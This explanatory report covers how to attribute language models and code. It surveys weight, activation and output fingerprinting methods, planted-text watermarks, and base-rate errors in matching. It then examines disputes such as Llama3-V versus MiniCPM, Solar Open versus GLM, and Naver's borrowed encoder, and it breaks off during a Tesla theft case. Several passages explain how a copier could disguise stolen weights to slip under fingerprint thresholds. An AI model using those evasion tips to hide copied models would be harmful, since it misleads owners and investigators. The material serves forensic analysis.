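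On LeaFBench, SELF was right 99.6% of the time with a cut-off of 24. That figure somewhat overstates its accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues compared several cut-offs on the same benchmark and 24 did best. A version of Llama 2 pruned to 1.3 billion weights without retraining scored 23.25, so it only just counted as related. SELF and the other methods in the comparison all missed a model made by merging in only a small share of another's weights.

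*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that uses far fewer numbers. It examines the gate matrix, which controls how strongly each signal passes through the part of a layer that follows attention. For each layer, the method estimates how many directions the matrix relies on, using its 128 largest singular values. It then averages these estimates over eight groups of layers, which reduces the entire model to eight numbers, and compares models by the squared correlation of those numbers.

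In He and colleagues' first test, the method correctly separated all 29 pairs, with related and modified models scoring at least 0.91 and unrelated ones at most 0.23. In a larger test of 120 pairs, a cut-off of 0.9 caught 90% of the related pairs but also flagged four of the 90 unrelated ones (4.4%). Because the method compares only eight numbers, unrelated models could easily match by chance, and He and colleagues acknowledged that they had not studied accidental matches in large collections of models. They also deliberately altered one model's gate matrices, which lowered its score to 0.89 while raising its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by only 3%. A copier might accept that loss to fall below the 0.9 cut-off.

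Most of these methods give a score and leave the analyst to choose the cut-off, but Zhang and Goldstein calculate the probability that a match is a coincidence. They take the vectors that both models assign to the same tokens and find the rotation that best aligns one set with the other. For an undisguised copy, this rotation hardly moves anything, so the sum of its diagonal entries is close to the number of dimensions, which is often several thousand. For independent models the sum is usually close to zero, and the probability of reaching a value T by chance falls roughly as exp(−T²/2). At T = 10 that is less than one in a billion trillion. If the thief may have reordered the dimensions, the calculation also has to allow for the number of possible orders.

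Such a result rules out chance but not every innocent explanation. Zhang and Goldstein count two models as related if they started training from the same random numbers, even if neither developer copied the other's trained weights.

### Fingerprints in what the model computes

REEF, published by Jie Zhang and colleagues in 2025, runs both models on the same 200 prompts and records their hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model passes from one layer to the next. It then works out which prompts produce similar hidden states in each model, and checks whether the two patterns agree. Rotating a model's hidden states changes the numbers but not this pattern, so the disguise in the worked example has no effect. REEF is also very good at recognising derived models, giving Code Llama and Llama 2 a score of 0.99, where HuRef gave 0.26.

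REEF also flags unrelated models. In the SELF study, Llama 2 scored about 0.2 against seven unrelated models when the prompts came from TruthfulQA, a set of trivia-style questions. With prompts from SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the scores rose to between 0.59 and 0.68, above the usual cut-off of 0.5. An accuser could therefore choose prompts that gave the result he wanted. Tang and colleagues found that even with TruthfulQA, all 672 of their unrelated pairs scored above 0.5, with an average of 0.73. The two studies used mostly different models, but their conflicting results with TruthfulQA are another reason to distrust a fixed cut-off.

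Tang and colleagues identified two causes. One is a statistical bias that appears when each hidden state has far more numbers than there are prompts. With 200 prompts and 8,192 numbers per hidden state, two random sets scored 0.976. A corrected formula reduced that to 0.001. The other cause, which is harder to remove, is that training makes models more alike. After the correction, seven independently developed models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another. When Tang and colleagues replaced the models' weights with random ones, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Models trained on similar text for similar tasks apparently organise it in similar ways.

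Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, measures how much each layer changes the hidden state, how that amount differs from the layer before, and how far the state has moved from its starting point. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classified all 770 pairs correctly. *AttnDiff* (2026) measures how a model's attention shifts between pairs of conflicting prompts, and takes the singular values of the difference. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, it recognised every related pair but correctly identified only 28.6% of the unrelated ones. They used the same cut-off for every method, but *AttnDiff*'s related pairs averaged 0.99 and its unrelated pairs 0.75, so a higher cut-off would probably have worked better for it.

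Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, identified models by how they refuse dangerous requests. They averaged a model's hidden states over harmful prompts, subtracted the average over harmless ones, and used the direction of the difference as the model's fingerprint. They tested the method on 76 models that other people had derived from six base families by compression, fine-tuning, merging or adding small trained components, and it matched every model to the right family. Independently trained models had similarity scores close to 0.

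Choosing among six known families is easier than deciding whether a model has any relative. REEF also scored 100% in a comparison of this kind with 48 derived models, despite its false matches elsewhere. Xu and Sheng proposed a cut-off of 0.2 for rejecting unrelated models, and it worked on the eight they tried. Removing a model's safety training reduced its similarity to the original to about 0.5, still well above the cut-off. Heavy pruning weakened the signal more, and a pruned Llama model scored only about 0.3 against other descendants of the same base. The study calls the fingerprint "behavioural", but an examiner needs access to the suspect's hidden states, which cannot be obtained from its answers.

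### Tests through an interface, and planted marks

If a company sells only access to a model, outsiders can examine only its output. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 32 models 250 unfinished prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and listed the 20 tokens each model ranked as most likely to come next. To score the similarity of two models, they divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one list for each prompt. The main version of the method takes the lists from hidden states near the end of the model, but using the final output worked better. Even with only the five most likely output tokens, a randomly chosen related pair scored higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair 87% of the time.

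TokenPrint is better at identifying a group of related models that includes a model's parent than at picking out the parent itself. Wu and colleagues tested it on five models that DeepSeek had made by further training published Qwen and Llama models, using it to rank 33 candidates as possible parents. The true parent came first once and second four times, usually behind a close relative. Wu and colleagues recommend using the method to narrow a search rather than as proof.

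A developer can make the test easier by planting a watermark before releasing or sharing a model, as Mistral did with Miqu. In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 300 short texts they had written about the jobs, habits and relationships of two invented families with six members in all. To check a suspect model, the owner gives it the first half of a text and measures how closely its continuation resembles the real second half. The owner then repeats this with ordinary texts and measures how reliably the scores distinguish the secret texts from the ordinary ones. Guessing would produce a result of 50%.

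Three freshly marked models scored 100%, and a model that had never seen the stories scored 55%. After the marked models were retrained on other people's typical fine-tuning data, they scored between 62% and 100%, depending on the model and the data. The same retraining mostly removed two older watermarks, which teach a model to give a fixed reply to a strange trigger phrase. But 62% is close to the unmarked model's 55%, so an owner with that result would need other evidence. The owner would also have to show that the stories existed before the suspect model did and had stayed secret, since a model could otherwise have learned them from the web.

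| Method | What it compares | What the examiner needs from the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| HuRef, SELF, He and colleagues' method | Combinations or singular values of weight matrices | The weights |
| REEF, TrFP, *AttnDiff*, refusal directions | Internal activity on chosen prompts | The weights, or the owner's help in reading the model's internal activity |
| TokenPrint's output version | The tokens ranked most likely to come next | An interface that lists them |
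| KinGuard | Continuations of secret texts | Ordinary text answers |

The most reliable tests therefore need access to the suspect model's weights, which a company hiding a theft is unlikely to provide. An owner could first test the model through its interface and, if the result was suspicious enough, ask a court to order access to the weights. Xu and Sheng also proposed a cryptographic proof that would let a developer show, without revealing its secret weights, that a published fingerprint came from them.

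### How many matches are wrong

A test with a low error rate can still produce mostly wrong matches if few of the models tested are derived from the owner's. Suppose an owner checks 1,000 public models, five of which descend from its own, using a test that detects 95% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, the test would flag about five derived models and ten unrelated ones.

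- Of the five derived models, it flags 4.75 on average.
- Of the 995 independent models, it flags 9.95.
- In all it flags about 15 models, and only about a third of them are derived.

At the 90% and 4.4% rates that He and colleagues measured in their larger test, the owner would get about 48 matches, and fewer than one in ten would be correct.

A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. Applying another test with the same 95% detection rate and 1% false positive rate to only the 15 flagged models would leave, on average, 4.5 derived models and 0.1 that were not derived. But independence is hard to achieve. REEF and TokenPrint, for example, may both wrongly flag models that look alike because they learned from the same text. Combining a weight test with a planted mark would work better.

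Small experiments also cannot show that a test's false positive rate is very low. If a test makes no mistakes on 90 unrelated pairs, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. TrFP made no mistakes on 672 unrelated pairs, which would suggest a rate below 0.5% if the pairs were independent, but they all came from the same seven families.

If a former employee has admitted copying the weights and his new company suddenly releases a similar model, the chance of a true match is much higher than five in 1,000 before anyone runs a test. HonestAGI's published analysis gave no such evidence against Huawei. It compared a dozen models, reported the most striking pair, and inferred a motive from Huawei's need to promote its chips.

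### Copied weights, distilled models and shared data

Two models can resemble each other because one developer copied the other's weights or trained on the other's outputs, or because both models learned from similar data. The tests give different results in each case.

| How the developer made the suspect model | Result of a weight test | Result of a test of hidden states or outputs |
|---|---|---|
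| Trained copied weights further | Usually matches the source | Usually matches the source |
| Distilled a stronger model into its own weights | No match with the stronger model | May resemble the stronger model |
| Distilled a stronger model into a third party's published weights | Matches the third party's model | Usually resembles the third party's model, and perhaps also the stronger one |
| Trained independently on similar data | No match | Can score as high as a real relative |

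DeepSeek's distilled models are an example of the third row. DeepSeek made them by training published Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its own much larger R1. SELF placed three of the distilled models within 5 of the Qwen or Llama models that supplied their weights, well under its cut-off of 24. An investigator who relied on that result would identify the source of the weights but miss R1's part in the training.

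Wu and colleagues measured how shared training data affects the overlap between models. Models of different sizes trained on identical text, without sharing any weights, had an average overlap of 0.48. Models fine-tuned from a known base had an overlap of only 0.39 with that base, and pairs with no documented connection had 0.22. A recurrent model also resembled Transformers trained on the same text, despite its quite different architecture. The resemblance appeared within the first 1% of training, before the models could answer the factual questions. A high score from an interface test is therefore weak evidence of copying when two developers may have bought or scraped much the same data.

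This distinction matters for an accusation that three US security agencies made on 8 September 2026. They accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Alibaba is also the supposed victim in the Pangu dispute.

A weight test could neither confirm nor refute this accusation, because distillation copies no weights. The best evidence is probably in the American developers' own records, which could show which accounts sent the queries, how many they sent, and whether the questions look like an attempt to collect training data. Similar answers alone would be much weaker evidence, especially now that any developer can scrape so much AI-written text from the web.

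Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Fingerprinting cannot determine how much distillation helped.

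### Descent, theft and permission

A strong weight match shows that two models share an origin. Most of these scores are the same in either direction, so an investigator also needs release dates or dated checkpoints to tell which model came first. A match also does not show who took the weights. A test on Miqu, for example, should have matched it to Llama 2 but could not have identified the leaker.

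A match also doesn't show whether the developer had permission. If Pangu did start from Qwen2.5-14B, the remaining questions would be whether Huawei met the terms of Alibaba's licence and whether it told the truth about training the model from scratch.

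## Matching a single module: four disputes over code and weights

Most tests that apply to a case like Pangu and Qwen compare whole language models, so they can miss a single borrowed part. SELF, for example, examines only a language model's first eight layers. It would not detect that a developer had taken someone else's vision encoder, the module that turns images into numbers the model can use.

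Four disputes between 2022 and 2026 centered on one module or a few features. Only the first, over the image generator NovelAI, began with a theft. In the other three, the alleged source was a published model that anyone could download, and people argued about credit, honesty and the rules of a contest.

### NovelAI: a module written after a leak

NovelAI is an online service that generates stories and pictures. It built its picture models by modifying Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had published. NovelAI's source code leaked in a breach on 6 October 2022, according to an encyclopaedia article hosted at iiab.live. Copies of its models also spread.

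A developer known as AUTOMATIC ran the web UI, a popular free interface for Stable Diffusion. After NovelAI's models leaked, AUTOMATIC added support for hypernetworks, small extra networks that adjust what the main model draws. This let people use the leaked models in the web UI. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, condemned the change and said AUTOMATIC had stolen code, according to a Reddit post cited by novelai.dev, a Chinese guide to the software. AUTOMATIC denied stealing any. On 13 October the Stable Diffusion forum on Reddit removed the web UI from its pinned guide.

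The complaint conflated helping people run stolen models with copying NovelAI's code. Helping people run the models may be wrong, but it does not require copying the code, because a programmer can often work out how to open a file by studying it. To find out whether the module contained NovelAI's code, an examiner would have to consider where each matching line could have come from.

Some lines have to match because a model file stores each layer under a name and with a fixed size, and a program written for other names or sizes cannot load the file without converting it. Two programmers who had never seen each other's work would write similar code to load the same file.

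Other matching lines could come from Stable Diffusion, since both projects built on its published code. A disputed line that also appears there is not evidence against AUTOMATIC. NovelAI's programmers could also have copied lines from the web UI, which was public before the breach. A match alone therefore does not show who wrote a line first, but the dated change histories of both projects could, if they are complete and genuine.

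A programmer could also have learned some of NovelAI's methods from a technical post in which the company described several of its changes to Stable Diffusion. One change was to guide the image with the second-to-last layer of the text encoder instead of the last, as an earlier model called Imagen had done. Anyone could have written that change from the description, but only after the post appeared.

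A line that none of this explains, such as a pointless step or a mistake found in the leaked code but in no earlier public project, would count against AUTOMATIC. The accusation and the denial are not enough to establish whether the module contained such a line.

### Llama3-V: a skill nobody had announced

In late May 2024, a small team including two Stanford undergraduates, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, launched Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. The team advertised it as better than GPT-4V, OpenAI's comparable model, according to Pandaily's *Stanford AI Project Authors Apologize for Plagiarizing Chinese Large Model*. Within days, other developers noticed that Llama3-V closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-source model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest.

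TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reported that Llama3-V's code was very similar to MiniCPM's, with some variables renamed. Both models also used the same tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens), including special symbols that ModelBest had newly defined. OpenBMB, which publishes MiniCPM, investigated and posted its findings on Hugging Face. After its staff renamed the parameters, Llama3-V ran on MiniCPM's code and settings file.

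That last result shows only that the two models have the same structure, with the same number and size of layers. Two teams can train quite different weights in the same structure. The special symbols are stronger evidence of copying, because an independent team would have had no reason to invent the same ones, but they are part of the tokeniser, not the trained weights.

The stronger evidence about the weights was that Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, texts more than 2,200 years old from China's Warring States period. ModelBest's researchers had spent months scanning the slips and labelling the characters by hand, then trained MiniCPM on the results without announcing it. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua computer scientist on the MiniCPM team, said the team had never published this data and that "even the error examples are the same", according to Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes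 for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*.

An unusual skill learned from private data is strong evidence of copying because a model has few ways to acquire it. General training on web text and photographs would not teach a model to read these characters, so a developer would need the labelled data, a similar collection of its own, or the trained model. A copier who doesn't know about the skill is also unlikely to remove it.

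Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, since all accurate models should give the same correct answers. Suppose a model that misreads a character on a bamboo slip picks one of ten lookalikes at random. Two independent models that both misread the same ten characters would make identical mistakes once in ten billion tries. In practice, models pick some lookalikes more often than others. If independent models chose the same wrong character half the time, they would agree on all ten about once in a thousand tries, so an examiner needs many shared errors. BestHub describes a comparison on 1,000 images of bamboo slips, which is large enough to provide them.

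The shared mistakes could also have come from distillation rather than copied weights. Someone with pictures of the slips could have trained another model on MiniCPM's readings, including the mistakes. But that person would have had to know about MiniCPM's hidden ability to read the slips, and would have had little reason to want it.

BestHub also reports that adding a little random noise to MiniCPM's weights produced a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V. This adds little evidence of copying, because a small amount of noise barely changes any model's behaviour. Subtracting one set of weights from the other would be more informative. A difference that looked like random noise would probably mean that somebody had taken MiniCPM's weights and disguised them, because further training usually leaves a more structured difference.

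The students admitted less than their accusers alleged. They conceded that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's, according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. In their apology, they said they had mainly helped a third member, Mustafa, promote the model and had not known about OpenBMB's work. They took responsibility for not checking that the project was original, and removed Llama3-V. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) said they had admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, said he knew nothing about the project and that it seemed to be the work of "a few undergrads", according to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code*.

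### Solar Open: a high score that meant nothing

South Korea's government is running a contest to develop national AI models so that the country does not have to rely on American or Chinese ones. Its Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams in August 2025 and required each to design and train its own model rather than fine-tune a foreign one.

On 1 January 2026, two weeks before the first results, Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the start-up Sionic AI, accused one of the teams, Upstage, of deriving its 100-billion-weight model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between some of the two models' layer-normalisation weights, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

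Layer normalisation rescales a model's hidden state to keep its numbers at a manageable size, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Developers normally start these weights at one, and they mostly stay positive during training. The ordinary weights of two independent models have a cosine similarity close to 0 because the positive and negative products of corresponding weights roughly cancel out. Layer-normalisation weights produce hardly any negative products, so their cosine similarity is high whatever the models have learned.

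Two lists of four weights are enough to show the effect.

| | Weights | Average | Weights minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0 |
| Model B | 1.0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0, −0.2, 0, 0.2 |

Training has changed different entries in each model, so the patterns have nothing in common. But the dot product of the original lists is 0.8 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 4.0, and each list has a length of √4.08, so the cosine similarity is 4.0 / 4.08, or 0.98. Subtracting each list's average first makes both the dot product and the similarity 0. This is the Pearson correlation, which compares only how the weights vary around their averages.

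The same thing happens with thousands of weights. If two unrelated lists each have a standard deviation equal to a fraction c of their average, their cosine similarity is about 1 / (1 + c²). When c is 23%, the similarity is about 0.95.

Upstage responded the next day with a public briefing for about 70 people, which it also streamed online. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs and checkpoints, DigitalToday reported. KoreaTechDesk described loss curves that began high and gradually fell, as expected when a model starts from random weights. A model that started from GLM's weights would have predicted text well from the start. Invented logs could show the same curve, but a full series of checkpoints that progresses smoothly from random weights to the released model would be very hard to fake.

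Kim also said that layer normalisation made up only about 0.0004% of the model. KoreaTechDesk reported this figure as the share of weights that matched GLM's, but Kim's version fits the size of the model. Each of its 48 layers has two sets of 4,096 layer normalisation weights, which gives about 393,000 out of 100 billion. Kim concluded from this that the other 99.9996% was completely different, but Ko's analysis could not show that because he had not compared those weights.

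Comparing the tokenisers supported Upstage's case more strongly. Solar Open's tokeniser has 196,000 entries and GLM's has about 150,000, and they share about 80,000. Kim divided the shared entries by the larger vocabulary and got an overlap of 41%. Dividing by the smaller one gives 53%. Both figures are well below the overlap between tokenisers from the same family, which is generally more than 70%.

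DigitalToday reported that Ko apologised on 3 January for publishing his claim "without more rigorously verifying the basis". His company, Sionic AI, then redid the comparison in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, adding a model known to derive from GLM and an unrelated Microsoft model.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
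| Solar Open and Microsoft's Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tuned GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A comparison with Phi before 1 January, or a comparison of mismatched layers, would have shown Ko that his score was ordinary. Solar Open's layers scored an average of 0.950 against the GLM layers in the same position and 0.940 against all the others. If the model had been copied, the same-position scores should have been much higher than the rest.

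Sionic AI was right not to treat the low correlation as proof of independence. A copier could destroy the correlation by reordering the model's internal dimensions, or by moving the scaling from the layer-normalisation weights into the matrices that follow them. These weights are therefore poor evidence for either side, and Upstage's training records were much better evidence against the accusation.

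Upstage did correct the licence notice for the software that runs Solar Open, so that it properly credited an open-source code base Upstage had used parts of. The software reuses components written for GLM models, which may have made the accusation look more plausible, but as in the Pangu dispute, borrowed code is not evidence of borrowed weights. The ministry later said that experts had criticised how Upstage and another contestant, SK Telecom, credited their references, but had considered this an ethical shortcoming, not a technical reason to fail them.

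### HyperCLOVA X: a match the developer confirmed

Days after Ko's apology, critics found that another contestant had reused weights. The vision encoder in Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think closely matched the one in Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*. This time both the cosine similarity and the Pearson correlation were high, so a shared positive average could not explain the match.

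Naver acknowledged that it had "strategically adopted a proven external encoder" because it was efficient and compatible with other software. The company compared the encoder to an optic nerve, which passes signals to the brain, and said it could replace the module with its own. Critics replied that an encoder also picks out what is important in an image and so does some of the brain's work. People in the industry estimated that the encoder makes up about 12% of the model's weights, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*.

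Alibaba had published the encoder, so the dispute was about the contest's rules. The call for proposals required a model developed domestically from design to pre-training, with no licensing problems involving other companies' models. It was less clear how this applied to a single module. On 7 January a ministry official said the ministry had set no specific criteria for building a model "from scratch" and that opinions differed about where a model begins.

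Eight days later the ministry eliminated Naver. DigitalToday's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* reported that the model had passed the performance tests but failed on independence. The ministry explained that teams had to at least initialise the weights (give them fresh starting values) and then train them themselves. They could use open-source software and ideas, but could not benefit from somebody else's training.

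The ministry also gave a narrower reason at its briefing, according to a transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026). It said external encoders were common in development, and that the problem was Naver's use of the weights "in a frozen state", without updating them. That suggests a team might pass if it trained a borrowed encoder further, but the requirement for fresh starting values would rule this out.

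Naver's account conflicts with the ministry's. Naver's technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), states that the vision encoder was "unfrozen throughout training" so that it could learn Korean landmarks and dense Korean text. It credits Qwen2.5-VL for the encoder's "architecture", which normally means the design and not the trained weights. The ministry's complaint also included an audio encoder. Naver did keep an audio encoder frozen in a smaller model, described in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), so the ministry may have confused the two encoders. DigitalToday's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* reported a different objection from the ministry, that Naver had fine-tuned some of Qwen's weights.

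A similarity score cannot show whether Naver froze the encoder. For example, INTELLECT-3's layer-normalisation weights correlated almost perfectly with GLM's, even though fine-tuning had changed more than 90% of those in the first three layers. Comparing the exact stored numbers would be more useful. If Naver had frozen the encoder, its weights would be identical to Qwen's, apart from any rounding when Naver saved them, whereas further training would leave small differences throughout.

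Naver explained that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed one was a small part of the model, but the ministry did not consider this because the evaluation had already closed. Naver had not asked about the rule beforehand. The ministry promised more specific standards for the next round, possibly with points based on how much of the training a team had done itself.

Whether the ministry's rule was sensible depends on the purpose of the contest. Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, argued that Korea needs the right to modify and run a model independently, but does not need to train every part from scratch. By that standard, a published encoder that Naver could replace poses a small risk, although Alibaba might change the encoder's licence terms. If the purpose is to ensure that Korean companies can train every part of a model themselves, reusing weights defeats it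 even when the licence allows reuse.

Naver declined to re-enter the contest. In June it presented its own vision encoder in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (Naver, 2026), which supports its claim that it could replace Qwen's encoder. Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research reached the third round in August (Money Today, 2026). In September the government chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to develop a separate cybersecurity model with up to 256 Nvidia B200 chips (The Korea Times, 2026).

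### Comparing source code

Source code needs different tests from weights, because a copier can rename every variable and rearrange the functions in an afternoon. MOSS, a program Alex Aiken developed in 1994 that universities use to catch copied homework, is designed to find matching code despite such changes.

It first removes spaces and other details that do not affect what the code does. It can also replace every variable name with the same symbol. The line "total = price * count + tax;" then becomes "v=v*v+v;", and so does a copy that reads "x = a * b + c;". MOSS next cuts the text into overlapping fragments. With a length of five characters, this line has four:

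- v=v*v
- =v*v+
- v*v+v
- *v+v;

A formula called a hash turns each fragment into a number, and identical fragments always produce the same number. Storing every number would take a lot of space, so MOSS compares a few neighbouring numbers at a time and keeps the lowest. If four neighbouring fragments produced 52, 17, 88 and 34, it would keep 17, then move along by one fragment and repeat. The numbers it keeps are the file's fingerprint.

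Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, who described this method in 2003, proved that it always detects a long enough match. With fragments of five characters and groups of four, any shared passage of at least eight characters gives the two files at least one number in common. Real searches use longer fragments, because eight-character matches in ordinary arithmetic turn up in almost every program. Because the fragments overlap, moving a function elsewhere in the file hides very little.

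MOSS finds similar passages but cannot determine why they are similar. Its user can supply a file of shared code, such as a teacher's template, to be ignored. It can also skip passages that appear in many of the files it compares. In the NovelAI dispute, an examiner would have supplied the original Stable Diffusion code as the file to ignore, then read the remaining matches by hand.

At that stage, oddities matter more than the total amount of matching code. A misspelt name, a leftover debugging message or a function that nothing calls can be strong evidence of copying, because two programmers rarely produce the same one independently. Some owners plant oddities deliberately. In *Feist v. Rural*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1991, a telephone company had put false entries in its directory, and four of them turned up in a rival's. The copying was undeniable, but the rival still won,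 because copyright does not protect facts such as names and telephone numbers.

US courts have to make a similar distinction for software. In the leading case, *Computer Associates v. Altai*, Claude Arney left Computer Associates for Altai in 1984 and took the source code of a module called ADAPTER, which let a program run on several operating systems. He used it to write about 30% of OSCAR, Altai's equivalent. Altai said it learned of the copying only when Computer Associates sued in 1988. Altai then assigned programmers who had not worked on the first version to rewrite the copied parts without access to ADAPTER.

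Altai had to pay $364,444 over the first version. To judge the rewritten one, which contained no copied lines, the federal appeals court in New York adopted a three-step test in 1992:

1. Describe the program at several levels of detail, from individual instructions up to its overall purpose.
2. At each level, remove whatever copyright does not protect. This includes parts that efficiency dictates, parts that outside factors such as compatibility or standard programming practice require, and anything already in the public domain.
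3. Compare what remains with the accused program, and consider how important any copied parts are to the original as a whole.

Little remained, and the court found no infringement in the rewritten version. Other federal courts have since used the same test or variations of it.

The filter also helps an examiner who only wants to know where code came from. Lines that compatibility requires, or that both programs took from an open-source library, are weak evidence of copying as well as poor grounds for a copyright claim. But code that copyright doesn't protect can still be evidence of copying. An efficient, previously secret algorithm might fail the copyright test because it is functional and still be a trade secret. If it appeared in a rival's product soon after an engineer changed jobs, that would be a reason to investigate.

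### Features that are hard to explain away

A match is useful to the extent that it is more likely if someone copied than if nobody did. Ko's cosine similarity of 0.95 is equally expected whether or not Upstage copied GLM, so it is not evidence of copying, and a score of 0.99 would have been no more informative.

A good feature is therefore one that an independent developer would probably not produce. It should be rare among comparable models or programs, which an examiner can find out only by checking some of them, as Sionic AI eventually did. It should have no function that forces developers to adopt it, and even a skilled team with the same goal and plenty of time should find it hard to arrive at independently.

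| Feature | Chance of a match without copying | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Layer names and sizes in code that loads a given file | High | The file requires them |
| High cosine similarity of layer-normalisation weights | Almost certain | The weights start at one and mostly stay positive |
| The same newly invented special symbols in a tokeniser | Low | Any other symbols would work as well |
| The same misreadings of unpublished characters | Very low | The training data was private, and nobody would choose the mistakes |
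| Strongly correlated weights throughout a vision encoder | Practically none | Independent training starts from different random numbers |

It can be hard to judge how rare a shared detail is. On 11 October 2022, AUTOMATIC's web UI gained a setting that changes the random numbers behind a picture, and according to novelai.dev, entering 31337 brought the results closer to NovelAI's own. Image generation doesn't require that number, so finding it in two programs could suggest copying. But it would be weaker evidence than a number like 48213, because 31337 is an old programmers' joke, "elite" spelled in digits, and developers choose it far more often.

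A feature can also pass all these tests and still point to the wrong source, for example if both developers copied an unusual spelling mistake from the same obscure library. An owner should therefore search older public code and models for the feature before accusing a rival.

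## What the choice of files shows about intent

People who trace a module to its source, or list the files an employee copied, often go on to infer a motive. They argue that nobody takes exactly these chip specifications or this vision encoder by accident, so the selection must show a strategic purpose. The argument has four premises:

1. The selection was narrow compared with what the person could have taken.
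2. Chance or convenience would not have produced it.
3. The items fit a rival's needs.
4. The person knew about those needs when taking them.

Two older cases from the self-driving car industry, both now closed, help test these premises. Because the engineer in each case admitted copying files, much of the argument was about why they did it.

### Anthony Levandowski and Waymo

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project. Anthony Levandowski helped found it and ran the team that built its LiDAR sensors, which map a car's surroundings by bouncing laser beams off them. In the summer of 2015 he told a colleague, Pierre Yves Droz, that it would be nice to create a self-driving start-up and that Uber would be interested in buying Waymo's LiDAR team.

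*Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (Alsup, 2017), a federal judge's ruling on Waymo's request for an injunction, describes what Levandowski did next. On 3 December 2015 he searched Waymo's internal network for instructions on logging in to the repository that held its hardware designs. On 11 December he installed the software needed to open it and downloaded more than 14,000 files. On 14 December he attached a portable storage device to his work laptop for about eight hours, and on 18 December he wiped the laptop by installing a new operating system. He exported more documents on 4 and 11 January 2016, and between those dates he told Droz that he planned to "replicate" Waymo's LiDAR at his new company. He resigned without notice on 27 January.

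Uber bought his start-up, Otto, that August for about $680 million in stock and put him in charge of its self-driving work. Waymo grew suspicious because several employees had left abruptly to join him, and a Google security engineer found the downloads around October, ten months after they happened. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. Uber settled by giving shares to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and revising its software, according to ITPro's *Ex-Google engineer to plead guilty for stealing driverless car technology*.

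Prosecutors charged Levandowski in 2019 with 33 counts of theft or attempted theft of trade secrets, one for each of 33 files. He pleaded guilty to one count, over an internal tracking document called "Chauffeur TL weekly updates – Q4 2015", and prosecutors dropped the other 32. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, he admitted downloading the document to benefit himself and Uber, and accepted that a reasonable estimate of the loss from his theft was up to $1.5 million.

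Fortune (2020) reported that Levandowski asked the judge, William Alsup, to reject the "sinister narrative" that he had stolen secrets worth billions to enrich himself and Uber. He wanted the sentence to reflect only the one document he had pleaded guilty to stealing. Alsup gave him 18 months in prison and called the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". President Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began serving the sentence.

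His guilty plea was about the tracking document, although anyone inferring his motive from the designs would have expected it to be about a laser circuit board. The document covered the project's goals, metrics and difficulties, which the head of a team has an ordinary reason to read about. The plea doesn't show that he cared less about the circuit boards, because plea bargains depend on what both sides will accept. His own admission established what he wanted the document for, which would not have been clear from the file itself.

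### Guangzhi Cao and Tesla

Guangzhi Cao was a computer vision scientist on Tesla's neural network team from 2017 until January 2019, when he left for the US arm of XPeng, a Chinese carmaker. Tesla sued him that March, alleging that he had uploaded complete copies of the source code for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, to his personal iCloud account. The copies contained more than 300,000 files and directories, according to the complaint quoted in Engadget (2019).

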